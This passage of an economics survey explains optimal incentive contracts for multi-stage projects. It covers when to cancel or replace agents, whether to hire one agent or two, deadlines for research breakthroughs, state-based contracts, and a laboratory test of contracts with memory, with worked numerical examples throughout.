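Suppose success earns the principal 50 and failure costs her 50, so she loses money on any project with a chance below one half. Without effort, *x* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Effort costs the agent 1 and gives him the better of two such draws. Levitt and Snyder's formulas then give:

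| Principal cancels | Pay for success | Pay for a warning | Expected pay | Principal's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 6.0 | None | 4.0 | 12.67 |
| If *x* is below 1/3 | 8.1 | 2.7 | 5.5 | 14.25 |
| If *x* is below 1/2 | 12.0 | 6.0 | 8.5 | 12.33 |

Cancelling every losing project more than doubles the wage bill. The principal does best to cancel only projects whose chance of success is below about one third, so she continues those between one third and one half even though she expects to lose money on them. Levitt and Snyder prove that she always wants to continue some losing projects if she wants high effort. Cancelling a project that is only just unprofitable saves her almost nothing but substantially weakens incentives. She also always wants to cancel some losing projects, because continuing one that is nearly certain to fail would reveal little about effort.

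(These results assume that she either always or never cancels at a given *x*. If she could leave the decision to chance, she could continue a tiny fraction of the losing projects and pay an enormous bonus when one of them succeeded. She could get as close as she liked to the first best this way, provided there was no limit on what she could pay.)

If the agent's report is too vague to write into a contract, the principal can let him decide whether to cancel. If she pays him 2.7 for cancelling and 8.1 for success, he cancels exactly when *x* is below one third, as she would want.

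If the principal cannot hand over the decision or commit to a cutoff, she will cancel every losing project she hears about. The agent foresees this, so the best contract that gets both honest warnings and high effort is the one in the last row of the table. It earns her less than a contract under which he says nothing and she never cancels. She could also get honest warnings at no extra cost by paying a flat wage, but she would have to give up on effort. That would earn her 12.5, slightly less than the 12.67 she earns without warnings.

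The principal also doesn't have to pay for honest warnings from people who had no part in producing the results, because they lose nothing by reporting bad ones. Levitt and Snyder see this as one reason auditors and outside consultants are valuable. Once a consultant has helped to change the organisation, he too has something to hide, which may be why such engagements tend to be short. Levitt and Snyder also suggest ways a principal can keep herself from intervening too often. She can move a team off site and give it its own budget, or take on so many projects that she has little time to interfere in any of them.

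## Should one agent do both stages, or two?

An agent hired only for the second stage does not affect the first-stage result. The principal can therefore leave him a rent after a first-stage failure without weakening the first-stage agent's incentive to work.

The student's teacher could use this by handing a failed project to a second student with the same costs and chances. With one student, who gave up after a failed review, her best profit was 2.75. With two, she pays the first student 2 for a pass and nothing otherwise, and offers the second 2.857 for a working program. Both students work when she wants them to. The first earns no rent, and the second earns his rent of 0.286 only one time in ten, so the teacher keeps 2.871 of the surplus of 2.9.

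In other projects the larger rent follows a success, which gives a single agent an extra reason to work in the first stage. Whether the principal should hire one agent or two therefore depends largely on which first-stage result leads to the larger rent.

### How the first stage changes the later rent

The one-stage rent formula implies a larger rent when effort adds less to the chance of success. Suppose effort costs 1 and an idle agent succeeds with probability 0.2. If effort adds 0.6 to that chance, the necessary bonus is 1.67 and the rent is 0.33. If effort adds only 0.3, the bonus is 3.33 and the rent is 0.67.

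Schmitz (2012) calls two stages synergistic if a first-stage success makes later effort more effective, and conflicting if it makes later effort less effective. The agent earns a larger rent after a failure if the stages are synergistic, and after a success if they conflict.

### The cost of one agent and of two

In this model, a success in either stage earns the principal the same revenue, and she wants effort in both stages whatever the first result. Effort costs *c* in each stage, and an agent who makes no effort succeeds with probability *p*. First-stage effort adds *d* to this probability. Second-stage effort adds γ₁ after a success and γ₀ after a failure. Agents are identical and risk-neutral, and none can pay a fine.

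With two agents, the principal faces two ordinary one-stage problems. She pays the first agent c/d for a first-stage success, which leaves him a rent of cp/d. She pays the second agent c/γ₁ or c/γ₀ for a second-stage success, depending on the first result, so his rent is cp/γ₁ or cp/γ₀. Her expected cost is

2c + cp/d + (p + d) × cp/γ₁ + (1 − p − d) × cp/γ₀.

A single agent, as before, gets his second-stage rent of cp/γ₀ after a first-stage failure, and a success must be worth c/d more to him than that. As long as this covers the rent he needs after a success, her expected cost is

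2c + cp/d + cp/γ₀.

One agent therefore costs her (p + d)(cp/γ₀ − cp/γ₁) more than two. This is positive for synergistic stages and negative for conflicting ones.

For example, let *p* be 0.2, *d* 0.4 and *c* 1:

| | Synergistic stages | Conflicting stages |
|---|---|---|
| Second-stage effort adds, after a success | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Second-stage effort adds, after a failure | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Second-stage rent after a success | 0.33 | 0.67 |
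| Second-stage rent after a failure | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Expected cost of one agent | 3.17 | 2.83 |
| Expected cost of two agents | 2.97 | 3.03 |

To see where the difference comes from, suppose the principal gave one agent both of the contracts she would offer to two. He would get 2.5 for a first-stage success, plus the second-stage bonuses. In the synergistic case, those bonuses would be worth 0.33 to him after a success and 0.67 after a failure, so a success would be worth only 2.17 more than a failure. He needs a gap of 2.5 to work, so he would idle in the first stage. The principal has to add 0.33 to the reward for a success, which she pays six times in ten. In the conflicting case, the gap would be 2.83, so she can cut the reward by 0.33 and he will still work.

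If the conflict is very strong, the agent will work in the first stage for the later rent alone. One agent then saves the principal the whole 1.5 she would expect to pay a separate first-stage agent. In the example, this happens if second-stage effort adds less than about 0.07 after a success. (Schmitz (2010), in *Should a principal hire one agent or two agents*, gave a shorter version of the argument that leaves this case out.)

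If the stages are independent, hiring one agent costs the same as hiring two. This is only because effort is all or nothing. In Ohlendorf and Schmitz's example, where the agent can vary his effort, the principal earns 0.598 with one agent and would earn 0.5 with two, because she could not use what the second agent stands to earn to motivate the first.

### When the principal does not always want effort

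Schmitz's 2005 paper shows that the principal prefers one agent if final success is worth little to her and two if it is worth a lot. The paper covers only synergistic stages. In its model, the first stage earns nothing by itself and succeeds only if the agent works.

Suppose first-stage effort costs 0.05 and succeeds half the time, and the second stage is the same as in the synergistic example. If the principal wants second-stage effort only after a first-stage success, she can hire one agent and pay him 1.67 if he succeeds in both stages. The 0.33 rent he expects from the second stage is enough to make him work in the first, so she doesn't need to pay him separately for first-stage effort, and her expected payment is 0.67. With two agents, her expected payment rises to 0.72 because the second agent gets the rent and she has to pay the first separately.

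If the principal also wants second-stage effort after a failure, a single agent expects the larger rent when he fails. One agent then costs her 1.72, and two cost 1.55. The additional effort raises the overall chance of success from 0.50 to 0.65. Moving from one agent who gives up after a failure to two who always work adds 0.883 to her cost, so it pays if success is worth more than 0.883/0.15 = 5.89.

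The two papers differ because the 2012 model assumes revenue is large enough for the principal to want effort in every case. Without that assumption, the synergistic example from 2012 gives the same pattern as the 2005 model. Hiring one agent who gives up after a first-stage failure costs 2.10, and the principal prefers this if each success is worth between about 2.86 and 7.22. Above 7.22, she prefers two agents who always work.

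The assumption also matters when the stages conflict. The student's stages conflict, yet the teacher did better with two students. She has no reason to pay for effort after a pass, so a single student has no later rent to look forward to. Schmitz acknowledges in the 2012 paper that the advantage of a single agent can disappear if effort after a success is so ineffective that the principal would rather do without it.

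### Replacing the agent only after a failure

In both papers' main comparisons, the principal decides at the outset who will do the second stage. She may have to if a newcomer would need long training. In 1998, for instance, NASA argued that training a replacement contractor on a climate project would delay the mission unacceptably.

If the principal can wait for the first result before choosing who does the second stage, she does best to keep the agent after a success and replace him after a failure. The agent then works in the first stage to earn the second-stage rent, and gets nothing if he fails. In the 2005 example, inducing effort in both stages under this policy costs 1.50, less than with one agent or with two chosen in advance. The same policy would lower the cost in the 2012 examples to 2.77 for synergistic stages and 2.63 for conflicting ones. Replacing the agent punishes him just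 as stopping the project would, but the principal does not lose the second stage.

Replacing the agent after a failure is also easier to commit to. The original agent would then need the same bonus as the newcomer, so the principal gains nothing by keeping him. If experience lowered his cost of effort, she might be tempted to keep him, but she would have to compensate the newcomer for the rent she had promised. In the example, replacement is worth planning only if effort costs the newcomer less than 1.26, and at that cost the compensation would exceed anything she could save by keeping the original agent.

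When the principal has to choose between one agent and two in advance, two are more attractive if she cannot commit. She can no longer let a single agent give up after a failure if paying him to continue has become profitable. The project value at which she switches to two agents falls from 5.89 to 5.56. She can then prefer the less valuable of two projects, as with the projects that were too good to fund. For example, she earns 2.11 from a project worth 5.55 but only 2.09 from one worth 5.60.

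Two agents might also collude. The second agent gets a larger rent after a failure, so he has a reason to bribe the first to fail. The principal can prevent this by paying the first agent more for a success. If the first agent would receive only half of any bribe, two agents cost the principal 1.63 instead of 1.55, still less than the 1.72 for one. The cost advantage of two agents disappears only if they can make side payments without loss.

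### Why the advice reverses for simultaneous tasks

When an agent does two tasks at the same time, the usual advice is to hire two agents if the tasks conflict and one if they do not. It comes from a 2005 model by Patrick Bolton and Mathias Dewatripont. Kusterer (2014), in *Incentive provision with multiple tasks and multiple agents*, sets out a version in which a merchant wants to sell two products. Promoting one raises its own chance of a sale but may lower the other's. (Hoppe and Kusterer also tested the model in a laboratory.)

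Let each product sell with probability 0.2 without promotion, and let promotion cost 1 and add 0.4. Kusterer's formulas give these expected costs of getting both products promoted:

| Promotion lowers the other product's chance by | One agent | Two agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.25 | 3.00 |
| 0.1 | 2.38 | 2.38 |
| 0.2 | 2.67 | 2.00 |

A single agent gets a bonus only if both products sell. Without a conflict, this scheme is cheap because an idle agent sells both only one time in twenty-five. With a conflict, each promotion undoes part of the other, so he needs a larger bonus. Two agents become cheaper as the conflict grows, because each agent's promotion reduces an idle partner's chance of a sale. In the last row, an idle agent never sells his product while the other works, so neither agent earns a rent.

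The order of the tasks matters even without a conflict. Hiring the agent to do the same two tasks one after the other would cost 3.00 if he saw the first result, but still only 2.25 if the principal could hide it from him. Feedback raises the cost here for the same reason as in the model of Lizzeri and colleagues.

Whether the principal prefers one agent or two also depends on what causes the conflict between tasks. When tasks are simultaneous, the agent chooses his efforts before either result exists, so one task can affect the other only through effort. When tasks are sequential, the first result can also affect the second task, and Schmitz's 2012 finding depends on this. In the 2013 published version, Schmitz adds the case in which first-stage effort itself lowers the chance of second-stage success. The principal then prefers two agents, as in the simultaneous model.

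For example, suppose second-stage effort raises the chance of second-stage success by 0.3 whatever the first result, and first-stage effort lowers it by 0.1. A single agent who idles in the first stage raises his chance of earning the second-stage bonus of 3.33 by 0.1, which is worth 0.33 to him. Hiring one agent costs the principal 3.33 in total. Hiring two, each paid for his own stage, costs 2.83, because the first agent does not care how his effort affects the second's chance of success.

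The first-stage outcome can also change an idle agent's chance of success in the second stage. Pi (2018), in *Another Look at Job Design with Conflicting Tasks*, studies this case and gets results that differ from Schmitz's. The rent formula shows why the results can differ. Suppose second-stage effort always adds 0.3 to the probability of success, but an idle agent succeeds with probability 0.4 after a first-stage success and 0.2 after a failure. First-stage success then raises the rent from 0.67 to 1.33, because an idle agent wins the bonus more often. One agent costs 3.17 and two cost 3.57, so the principal should hire one even though first-stage success makes second-stage success more likely.

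*Job design with sequential tasks and outcome externalities revisited* (Pi, 2014) finds a similar reversal for costs. If the first result changes a fixed cost of the second stage, and the change is not too large, two agents are better for conflicting tasks and one is better for synergistic tasks. If it changes the marginal cost of effort, the opposite holds. So the principal needs to know how an early success changes the later rent, not just whether it helps or hinders later work.

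### One contractor or two for a public project

Governments face this choice when they have infrastructure designed and built. When Schmitz wrote the 2012 paper, Kentucky law required separate contractors for designing and building two new Ohio River bridges, and hiring a single contractor would have required action by the state legislature. One contractor was in charge of both stages of the Port of Miami Tunnel, which had an estimated cost of a billion dollars. The San Diego Association of Governments announced at the outset of a road-toll project that it would choose a separate contractor for full implementation.

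In Schmitz's model, the first stage succeeds if the designer finds an innovative design, and the second succeeds if the builder meets a goal such as finishing within budget. If the new design makes the builder's care matter less to the result, the builder needs a larger rent. The government should then give both jobs to one contractor, who will work harder on the design to earn that rent. If the new design makes careful building more effective, the government should hire two contractors. Schmitz considers it plausible that the builder's chances depend on the design and not on how hard the designer worked to find it.

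All this assumes that contractors cannot pay penalties large enough to remove their rents. If they could, the model would give no reason to prefer either arrangement. The model also leaves out any savings from having one firm do both jobs, such as those from experience gained during the design.

In his 2003 analysis of public-private partnerships, which Kusterer summarises, Oliver Hart gives a different reason for combining stages. The stages here are building a facility and running it. The builder can make investments that lower the later running costs, some of which also improve the service while others make it worse. A contractor who both builds and runs the facility benefits from lower costs either way, so he makes the good investments but too many of the bad ones. A separate builder doesn't benefit from lower running costs, so he makes neither kind. The government should therefore combine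 the stages if the good investments matter more.

In the version of Hart's model that Kusterer describes, hiring one main contractor produces the same incentives as a combined contract if the builder is in charge and subcontracts the running of the facility. If the operator is in charge and subcontracts the building, the builder has no reason to lower the running costs, and the incentives are the same as with two separate contracts.

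## How does the model extend to many stages?

A contract for two stages that can each succeed or fail needs at most four payments. Thirty such stages have more than a billion possible histories, and the agent's pay could in principle differ for each one. Researchers studying longer projects therefore look for a simpler contract that serves the principal just as well, such as one based on a running total, a deadline or a single number that sums up the past.

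### One number for the whole history

In *On Repeated Moral Hazard with Discounting* (1987), Spear and Srivastava summarized the history with one number, the agent's continuation utility, which is the utility he expects from the rest of the contract. Suppose that periods are technically independent and that two histories leave the agent with the same continuation utility. After both histories, he has the same actions available, and each action gives the same odds of each outcome. His earlier effort depended only on how much utility he expected after each history, so the principal can change how she delivers that utility without affecting that effort. If she earned more after one history than after the other, she could therefore use the better continuation after both. The two-stage method used the same idea when it assigned the principal a payoff for each continuation utility.

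Georgiadis writes out the problem for a risk-averse agent who works forever. Output in each period is high with probability p₁ if he works and p₀ if he is idle, and effort costs him *c*. At the start of a period, the principal owes him a utility of *U*. She chooses u_H and u_L, his utility from this period's wage after high and low output, and U_H and U_L, what she will owe him from the next period on. Her best payoff V(U) is the largest value of

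p₁[S_H − h(u_H) + δV(U_H)] + (1 − p₁)[S_L − h(u_L) + δV(U_L)]

subject to (u_H + δU_H) − (u_L + δU_L) ≥ c/(p₁ − p₀)

and p₁(u_H + δU_H) + (1 − p₁)(u_L + δU_L) − c ≥ U.

S_H and S_L are her revenues from high and low output, h(u) is the wage that gives the agent a utility of *u*, and δ is the discount factor. Each bracket contains this period's revenue, minus the wage, plus the discounted value of facing the same problem next period with a new debt. The first constraint, the incentive constraint, requires that the agent gain enough more from high output, in current and future utility combined, to cover his effort. The second, the promise-keeping constraint, requires the principal to deliver at least the *U* she owes.

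Georgiadis shows that she rewards high output with both a higher wage and a higher continuation utility. Take the earlier risk-averse agent, with u(w) = 2√w, chances of success of 0.8 and 0.3, and an effort cost of 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, his outside option of 10 per period is worth 100 in total. The first period of the best contract is then:

| Result | Wage | Utility from the wage | Continuation utility |
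|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 30.47 | 11.04 | 100.4 |
| Failure | 29.38 | 10.84 | 98.4 |

A success gives him 0.2 more utility today than a failure does and 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 more later, for the necessary total of 2. In every later period, a success again permanently raises the utility from his wage by 0.04, and a failure permanently lowers it by 0.16, ignoring the remote chance that a long run of failures brings his wage down to zero. Rogerson's condition holds throughout. Because each reward is spread over all later periods, the discounted risk premium for the whole relationship is only 0.16, the same as for a single one-period contract. Repeating the one-period contract forever would raise the premium to 1.6.

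The utility the principal owes the agent is no longer enough, as a single number, to determine the rest of the contract when the agent knows something about his future that she does not, for example because he has saved in secret or because his hidden effort has lasting effects. Two agents to whom she owes the same utility may then respond differently to the same contract.

### When only totals matter

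In this example, the agent's wage depends on how many times he has succeeded, not on when. His total pay still depends on the order, since an early success raises his wage for longer. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1987), in *Aggregation and Linearity in the Provision of Intertemporal Incentives*, found conditions under which the order does not affect total pay. They assume that the agent has constant absolute risk aversion, that his effort has a monetary cost, and that he receives and spends his pay only at the end. They also assume that periods are independent and identical, and that he sees each result before he acts again.

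Under these assumptions, the agent's past earnings do not affect his attitude to further risk. The principal therefore faces the same problem in every period, whatever the earlier results, and a success always adds the same amount to the agent's pay. Suppose the chance of success is again 0.8 with effort and 0.3 without, effort costs 1, the agent could earn 25 per period elsewhere, and his risk aversion is 0.5. The best one-period contract pays 24.58 plus 2.02 for a success. The best ten-period contract pays 245.8 plus 2.02 for each success, so a principal who sees only the total number of successes at the end does as well as one who sees each result when it happens.

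If each period has more than two possible results, the principal needs to know how many times each result occurred. In the continuous version, effort sets the average growth of output and the noise is Brownian. The principal then needs to know only total output, and pay is a fixed sum plus a share of that output. If effort *e* adds *e* to average output and costs ke²/2, the best share is 1/(1 + ηkσ²), where η is the agent's risk aversion and σ² is the variance of output.

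Which contract works well depends on whether the agent can adjust his effort along the way. Georgiadis contrasts this setting with a case from Mirrlees in which the agent acts once, many results follow, and a flat wage with a harsh punishment for a very low total comes close to the first best. Under this contract, an agent who acted in every period would ease off as soon as his total was safe. A constant reward per success gives him the same reason to work whatever his total so far.

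### A deadline for one breakthrough

Limited liability rules out this simple solution, because the principal again wants to use later rents as rewards. In research projects, limited liability also leads to deadlines. *Breakthroughs, Deadlines, and Self-Reported Progress* (Green and Taylor, 2016) starts with a project that needs one breakthrough, worth Π to the principal. She pays *c* per year to keep the project going. If the agent works, the breakthrough arrives at rate λ. He can instead divert the funds, which is worth φ per year to him and stops all progress. Both parties are risk-neutral and do not discount the future.

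In the earlier models, an agent who could not succeed without effort earned no rent. Here he earns one because idleness itself pays. With *T* years of funding left, he could divert the money until the end and collect φT, so a contract that gets him to work must leave him at least that much. A breakthrough also ends his chance to divert anything more. The reward for a breakthrough at time *t* is therefore

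φ(1/λ + T − t),

which pays him for working now and for the funding he gives up by finishing early.

Suppose a breakthrough takes one year of work on average and is worth 10, and funding costs 1 per year, all of which the agent can divert. If the principal could observe effort, she would never stop, because an unfinished project is as promising as it was on the first day. With hidden effort, her profit is

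(Π − c/λ)(1 − e^(−λT)) − φT,

which is highest at T = (1/λ) ln((λΠ − c)/φ), here ln 9 or about 2.20 years. She then earns 5.80 and abandons one project in nine. A longer deadline would raise the agent's rent for certain, but she would need the extra time only in that one case.

### Two breakthroughs, one of them hidden

Now suppose the project needs two breakthroughs, each taking a year of work on average, and earns the principal 10 only after both. If she could see the first breakthrough, she would set a deadline of 2.58 years for it and, when it arrived, add a year to the remaining time. That extra year would be the agent's entire reward for the first breakthrough. The principal would earn 4.17 under this arrangement.

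In Green and Taylor's main model, only the agent sees the first breakthrough, so an agent without one could claim it just before the deadline and divert another year's funding. The principal could ignore the first stage and set a single deadline for the whole project, but an agent who had made no progress would give up before the end. With a month left, even an immediate breakthrough would leave him only an 8 percent chance of finishing on time. To keep him working, the final reward would have to be at least 13.5, more than the project is worth.

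The principal can improve on this by asking for a report shortly before the deadline. If the agent admits that he has made no progress, she stops the project and pays him what he could have gained by diverting funds in the remaining time. He therefore has no reason to lie. She loses nothing by stopping, because he would have done no more work, and she saves money if diverted funds are worth less to him than they cost her.

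She can do better still by giving him a reason to keep working. Green and Taylor's best contract has a soft deadline, here after 1.97 years. Until then the agent need not report anything. At the soft deadline, she asks whether he has had a breakthrough:

- If he says yes, he gets a hard deadline, 1.32 years later, to finish the project.
- If he says no, he goes on probation. She keeps funding him but stops the project at random, at a constant rate of 0.76 per year. If he reports a breakthrough before that, he gets the same 1.32 years to finish.

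An agent who falsely reported a breakthrough could divert 1.32 years of funding. He expects the same utility, 1.32, if he stays on probation, so he has no reason to lie. His continuation utility stays at that level because each year of work is worth 1 to him and the risk of termination reduces his expected utility by 0.76 × 1.32 = 1 per year. An agent who has had a breakthrough expects 2.32 if he reports it, and he prefers a short deadline to the risk of termination. If he finishes before the soft deadline, his final reward is 5.29 minus the number of years elapsed. After the soft deadline, the reward falls from 4.08 just after he reports the first breakthrough to 1.76 at the hard deadline.

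Termination is random because two breakthroughs are very unlikely when little time remains. The chance is 2.6 percent in three months but 9.0 percent in six. An even chance of six months or nothing therefore makes success more likely than a guaranteed three months, and it requires no more funding on average if the agent uses all the time allowed. The principal can secretly draw a termination date when probation begins instead of drawing lots every day.

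In the example, the agent completes the project 84 percent of the time and the principal earns 3.38, which is 0.79 less than if she could see the first breakthrough. She would start the project only if it were worth at least 5.51. That threshold would fall to 4 if the project needed only a single breakthrough that took two years on average, and to 2 for either project if there were no incentive problem.

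The agent's continuation utility depends on whether he has had the first breakthrough, so a single value no longer summarizes the past. The principal has to keep track of what she owes him with and without the breakthrough.

Green and Taylor also find that the principal gains from making reports slightly burdensome for the agent, as long as she asks for them only after the soft deadline. The prospect of this burden makes lying less attractive even if he never has to report, and he avoids it if he finishes early. She also does better if the first stage is somewhat harder than the second. Unlike the principals who gain by withholding information from an agent, she would do worse if he could not see his progress either. He would be easier to motivate, but she could no longer spare projects that had passed the first stage from cancellation.

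*Setbacks, Shutdowns, and Overruns* (Feng, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) considers a contractor who can hide his idleness by inventing setbacks or delaying reports of real ones. The best contract again has a soft deadline, and after a late setback the project is randomly either cancelled or given the shortest extension that could still work. In *Optimal Project Management*, the agent can speed up progress at the risk of a breakdown. The best contract lets him take this risk when the project is far from completion and, under further assumptions, requires the safe method once progress passes a threshold. *Dynamic moral hazard with sequential tasks* (2019) derives the best contract with full commitment for an infinite-horizon problem in which the agent must finish one task before starting a second.

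Not every such model has deadlines. Green and Taylor note that the best contract has no deadline in Toxvaerd's 2006 model, where the agent is risk-averse and both parties see each breakthrough.

### When early success is news about the project

Green and Taylor assume that the project is known to be feasible, while Wolf (2018), in *Informative Milestones in Experimentation*, assumes that nobody knows whether it is good. A bad project can pass the first stage, but more slowly than a good one, and it can never pass the second. Both parties see every success, and the agent bears a cost of effort instead of diverting funds. If both parties knew the project was good, the principal could reach the first best, because success requires effort.

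Suppose the project is as likely to be good as bad. With effort, a good one passes the first stage at a rate of 2 per year and a bad one at a rate of 1. A good project then passes the second stage at a rate of 1 per year and is worth 10, while effort costs 1 per year. Using Wolf's formulas, one can calculate how the time of the first success affects the second stage:

| First success | Chance that the project is good | Efficient second deadline | Deadline if the second stage stood alone | Final bonus with that deadline |
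|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost at once | 0.67 | 2.89 years | 1.45 years | 3.12 |
| After 1 year | 0.42 | 1.89 years | 0.95 years | 4.50 |
| After 2 years | 0.21 | 0.89 years | 0.45 years | 6.77 |

Slow progress makes the principal pessimistic, so she allows less time and offers a larger bonus. The agent can exploit this. Suppose he secretly does nothing for a year, then starts work and succeeds almost at once. He knows that the project is good with probability 2/3, but he gets a bonus meant for someone who puts that probability at 0.42. The second stage is then worth 1.11 to him, compared with 0.60 for an agent who worked from the start and succeeded immediately.

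To stop the agent from delaying, the principal has to reward early success more. She can pay a bonus at once or promise a longer deadline for the second stage. The longer deadline also makes final success more likely, and after a very early first success she uses it alone. But making the second stage more valuable after a late success increases what the agent gains by secretly delaying. As time passes, she therefore relies less on longer deadlines and more on immediate bonuses.

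In Chen and Chiu's model, the principal never needed a milestone payment, because a deferred reward did at least as well. That result fails here because hidden effort leaves the agent with private information about the second stage. If she can, the principal also replaces an agent whose first success comes late, because a successor has no such information to exploit. In Schmitz's models, she replaced the agent only after a failure.

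### Attempts the principal never sees

*Sequential Contracts* (Ezra, Feldman and Schlesinger, 2024) models an agent who goes through many intermediate outcomes and shows the principal only the best. For example, a recruiter might interview several candidates and present one, or a data scientist might test several methods. The agent bears the cost of every attempt.

The agent's problem is the same as the Pandora's Box problem, which Weitzman solved in the 1970s for boxes with independent contents. For each untried action, the agent calculates a reservation value *z*, at which the expected gain from a payment above *z* equals the cost of trying the action. He tries actions in descending order of reservation value and stops when the best payment so far is at least as high as every remaining reservation value.

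Suppose the data scientist has two methods. Method A costs 1 and gives a half chance of a result worth 10. Method B costs 3 and gives a 0.4 chance of a result worth 20. If the principal offers a share α of the reward, the reservation values are 10α − 2 and 20α − 7.5. His plan changes only at three values of α:

| Share | Agent's plan | Expected reward | Principal's profit at the lowest such share |
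|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 0.375 | A only | 5 | 4.00 |
| 0.375 to 0.55 | A, then B if A fails | 9 | 5.63 |
| Above 0.55 | B, then A if B fails | 11 | 4.95 |

The best share is 0.375. Ezra and colleagues prove that when actions are independent, the number of such changes grows only moderately with the size of the problem, so a computer can find the best share quickly by checking each one. It can also find the best unrestricted contract quickly if the number of possible outcomes is fixed. Even with only three outcomes, the best unrestricted contract can earn the principal more than any fixed share does, by a factor that grows in proportion to the number of actions.

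If the actions' results are correlated, the agent also learns something from each failure about the methods he has not yet tried. Guaranteeing any fixed fraction of the best profit is then NP-hard, even though the project can only succeed or fail.

### Contracts that follow the state of a project

Computer scientists often describe a long project as a Markov decision process. At each step the project is in some state, and the chances of each possible next state depend only on the current state and the agent's action. The student's project is a two-step example, in which the result of the review is the state at the start of the second step.

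Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Contractual Reinforcement Learning*, let pay depend on the current state and the next one, and solve the problem backwards from the last step. At each step, they choose the most profitable action in each state and the cheapest payments that induce it, given what the agent expects to gain from the next state on. *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* (2026) uses the same procedure and notes that it requires perfect information about how the agent's actions change the state.

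Wu and colleagues present the result as the principal's optimal contract, but the procedure leaves out threats she would later regret. In the student's project, it produces the renegotiation-proof contract, which earns the teacher 2.614. If she can commit, another contract earns her 2.75. That contract also bases pay only on the current and next states, but the procedure doesn't find it.

Even with commitment, pay that depends only on the state can be too restrictive when two paths lead to the same state. Bollini and colleagues prove this with a three-step example. At the start, the agent can spend 1/4 to earn the principal 1, or do nothing and earn her nothing. Both choices lead to the same state, where he can spend 1/2 to earn her 2 for sure, spend 1/8 to earn her 2 with probability 1/2, or do nothing. To get him to choose the sure reward, she must pay him 3/4 for it, which leaves him a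 rent of 1/4.

If the principal cannot base later pay on the past, the agent collects this rent whatever he did at the start, so she must pay another 1/4 for the initial effort. Her profit is 2. If she can, she offers the 3/4 only to an agent who made the initial effort. The later rent then covers the cost of that effort, and her profit rises to 9/4.

The principal can replace the history with what she owes the agent, as in Spear and Srivastava's method. Bollini and colleagues call this a promise. Their algorithm works backwards through a table with a row for each state and a column for each promise in a finite list, again with an incentive constraint and a promise-keeping constraint.

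Rounding the promises can let the agent gain up to ε by disobeying. To correct this, the principal replaces each payment *p* with (1 − √ε)p + √ε r, where *r* is her own reward at that step. Since the agent now has a small stake in her reward, any deviation that still tempts him reduces it only slightly. If rewards are at most 1 per step and the project has H steps, she loses at most (H + 1)√ε. *Stochastic Principal-Agent Problems* (2023) also uses contracts that depend on the history, in a model where the principal acts too and the agent reports private information.

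The principal may also have to learn the probabilities. Wu and colleagues study a principal who repeats a project *T* times, each time with an agent who already knows the probabilities. She sees his actions afterwards but cannot base pay on them. If she knows his costs and some technical assumptions hold, her average shortfall from the paper's benchmark contract shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√T, so repeating the project a hundred times as often cuts the shortfall to about a tenth.

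Some of this work is intended for AI agents. *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proposes using contracts to coordinate them. Dütting and colleagues suggest paying an AI marketing agent based on profit or audience engagement instead of the amount of text it processes.

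## Do people and firms behave as the models predict?

The models assume that the principal finds the cheapest contract and that the agent responds exactly to its incentives. Experimenters can test both assumptions in a laboratory, where they set the costs and probabilities and can see the effort hidden from the principal. In *Hidden Action and Outcome Contractibility*, Hoppe and Schmitz studied one-stage jobs and found that hidden effort depended crucially on whether pay could be tied to the outcome, as the theory predicts. Fewer experiments have studied jobs with two stages.

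### A two-period job in the laboratory

In *Repeated moral hazard and contracts with memory: A laboratory experiment*, Nieken and Schmitz (2012) randomly paired 358 students in Cologne, one as principal and one as agent. Each pair played once and anonymously. In each of two periods, the agent could pay 20 taler, the experiment's currency, to make success certain, or pay nothing and succeed half the time. Each success earned the principal 70 taler. The first result had no effect on the second period, and both players saw it before the agent acted again.

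The principal first chose one of eight contracts. Four had no memory and paid 25, 30, 35 or 40 for each success. The other four paid 50, 60, 70 or 80, but only if both periods were successful.

Without memory, a payment of *z* per success motivates the agent only if z − 20 ≥ z/2, so *z* must be at least 40. The principal then keeps 140 − 80 = 60. With memory, the agent receives *z* only if he succeeds twice, so he stops working after a failure. After a success he works under all four contracts, since each pays at least 40. In the first period he compares z − 40, his gain from working twice, with (z − 20)/2, his gain from idling first and then working only if he succeeds. He works in the first period if *z* is at least 60, which leaves the principal 80. The surplus is 100 in both cases, but memory cuts the agent's rent from 40 to 20.

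The contract that pays 60 is also renegotiation-proof. After a failure, the principal would earn 70 − 40 = 30 by paying for effort but expects 35 if she pays nothing.

| Contract | Predicted profit | Principals who chose it | Actual average profit | Agents who worked in the first period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 per success | 45 | 15 | 51.00 | 1 of 15 |
| 30 per success | 40 | 12 | 56.67 | 2 of 12 |
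| 35 per success | 35 | 16 | 37.19 | 3 of 16 |
| 40 per success | 60 | 13 | 46.15 | 6 of 13 |
| 50 for two successes | 62.5 | 36 | 65.56 | 10 of 36 |
| 60 for two successes | 80 | 22 | 71.82 | 16 of 22 |
| 70 for two successes | 70 | 40 | 68.25 | 38 of 40 |
| 80 for two successes | 60 | 25 | 56.40 | 21 of 25 |

Most principals (69 percent) chose a contract with memory. These contracts earned more than contracts without memory that cost the same after two successes, although the difference in earnings between paying 50 for two successes and paying 25 for each success was not statistically significant. The predicted contract earned the most, but only 12 percent of principals chose it. The most common choice was a payment of 70.

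The predicted contract was only slightly more profitable on average than the most popular one, which offered 70. The predicted contract's average profit implies that 18 of the 22 pairs succeeded twice, two succeeded once and two never did. If one of the 18 had failed twice instead, the average would have been 68.18, just below the 68.25 that principals averaged when they offered 70. The difference is still highly significant in the rank test that Nieken and Schmitz use, because 18 principals earned 80 and nobody who offered 70 could earn more than 70.

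Paying 70 may also have been sensible. At 60 the agent is indifferent between working and idling in the first period. The theory assumes that he works, but six of the 22 agents offered 60 idled. Of the 40 offered 70, only two idled, and the menu had no amount between 60 and 70.

In the second period, 14 of 18 agents under the predicted contract worked after a success, and none of the four who had failed did. Four people are too few to show much, but the evidence from all the contracts with memory together is much stronger. Under those contracts, 77 of 98 agents worked after a success and two of 25 after a failure.

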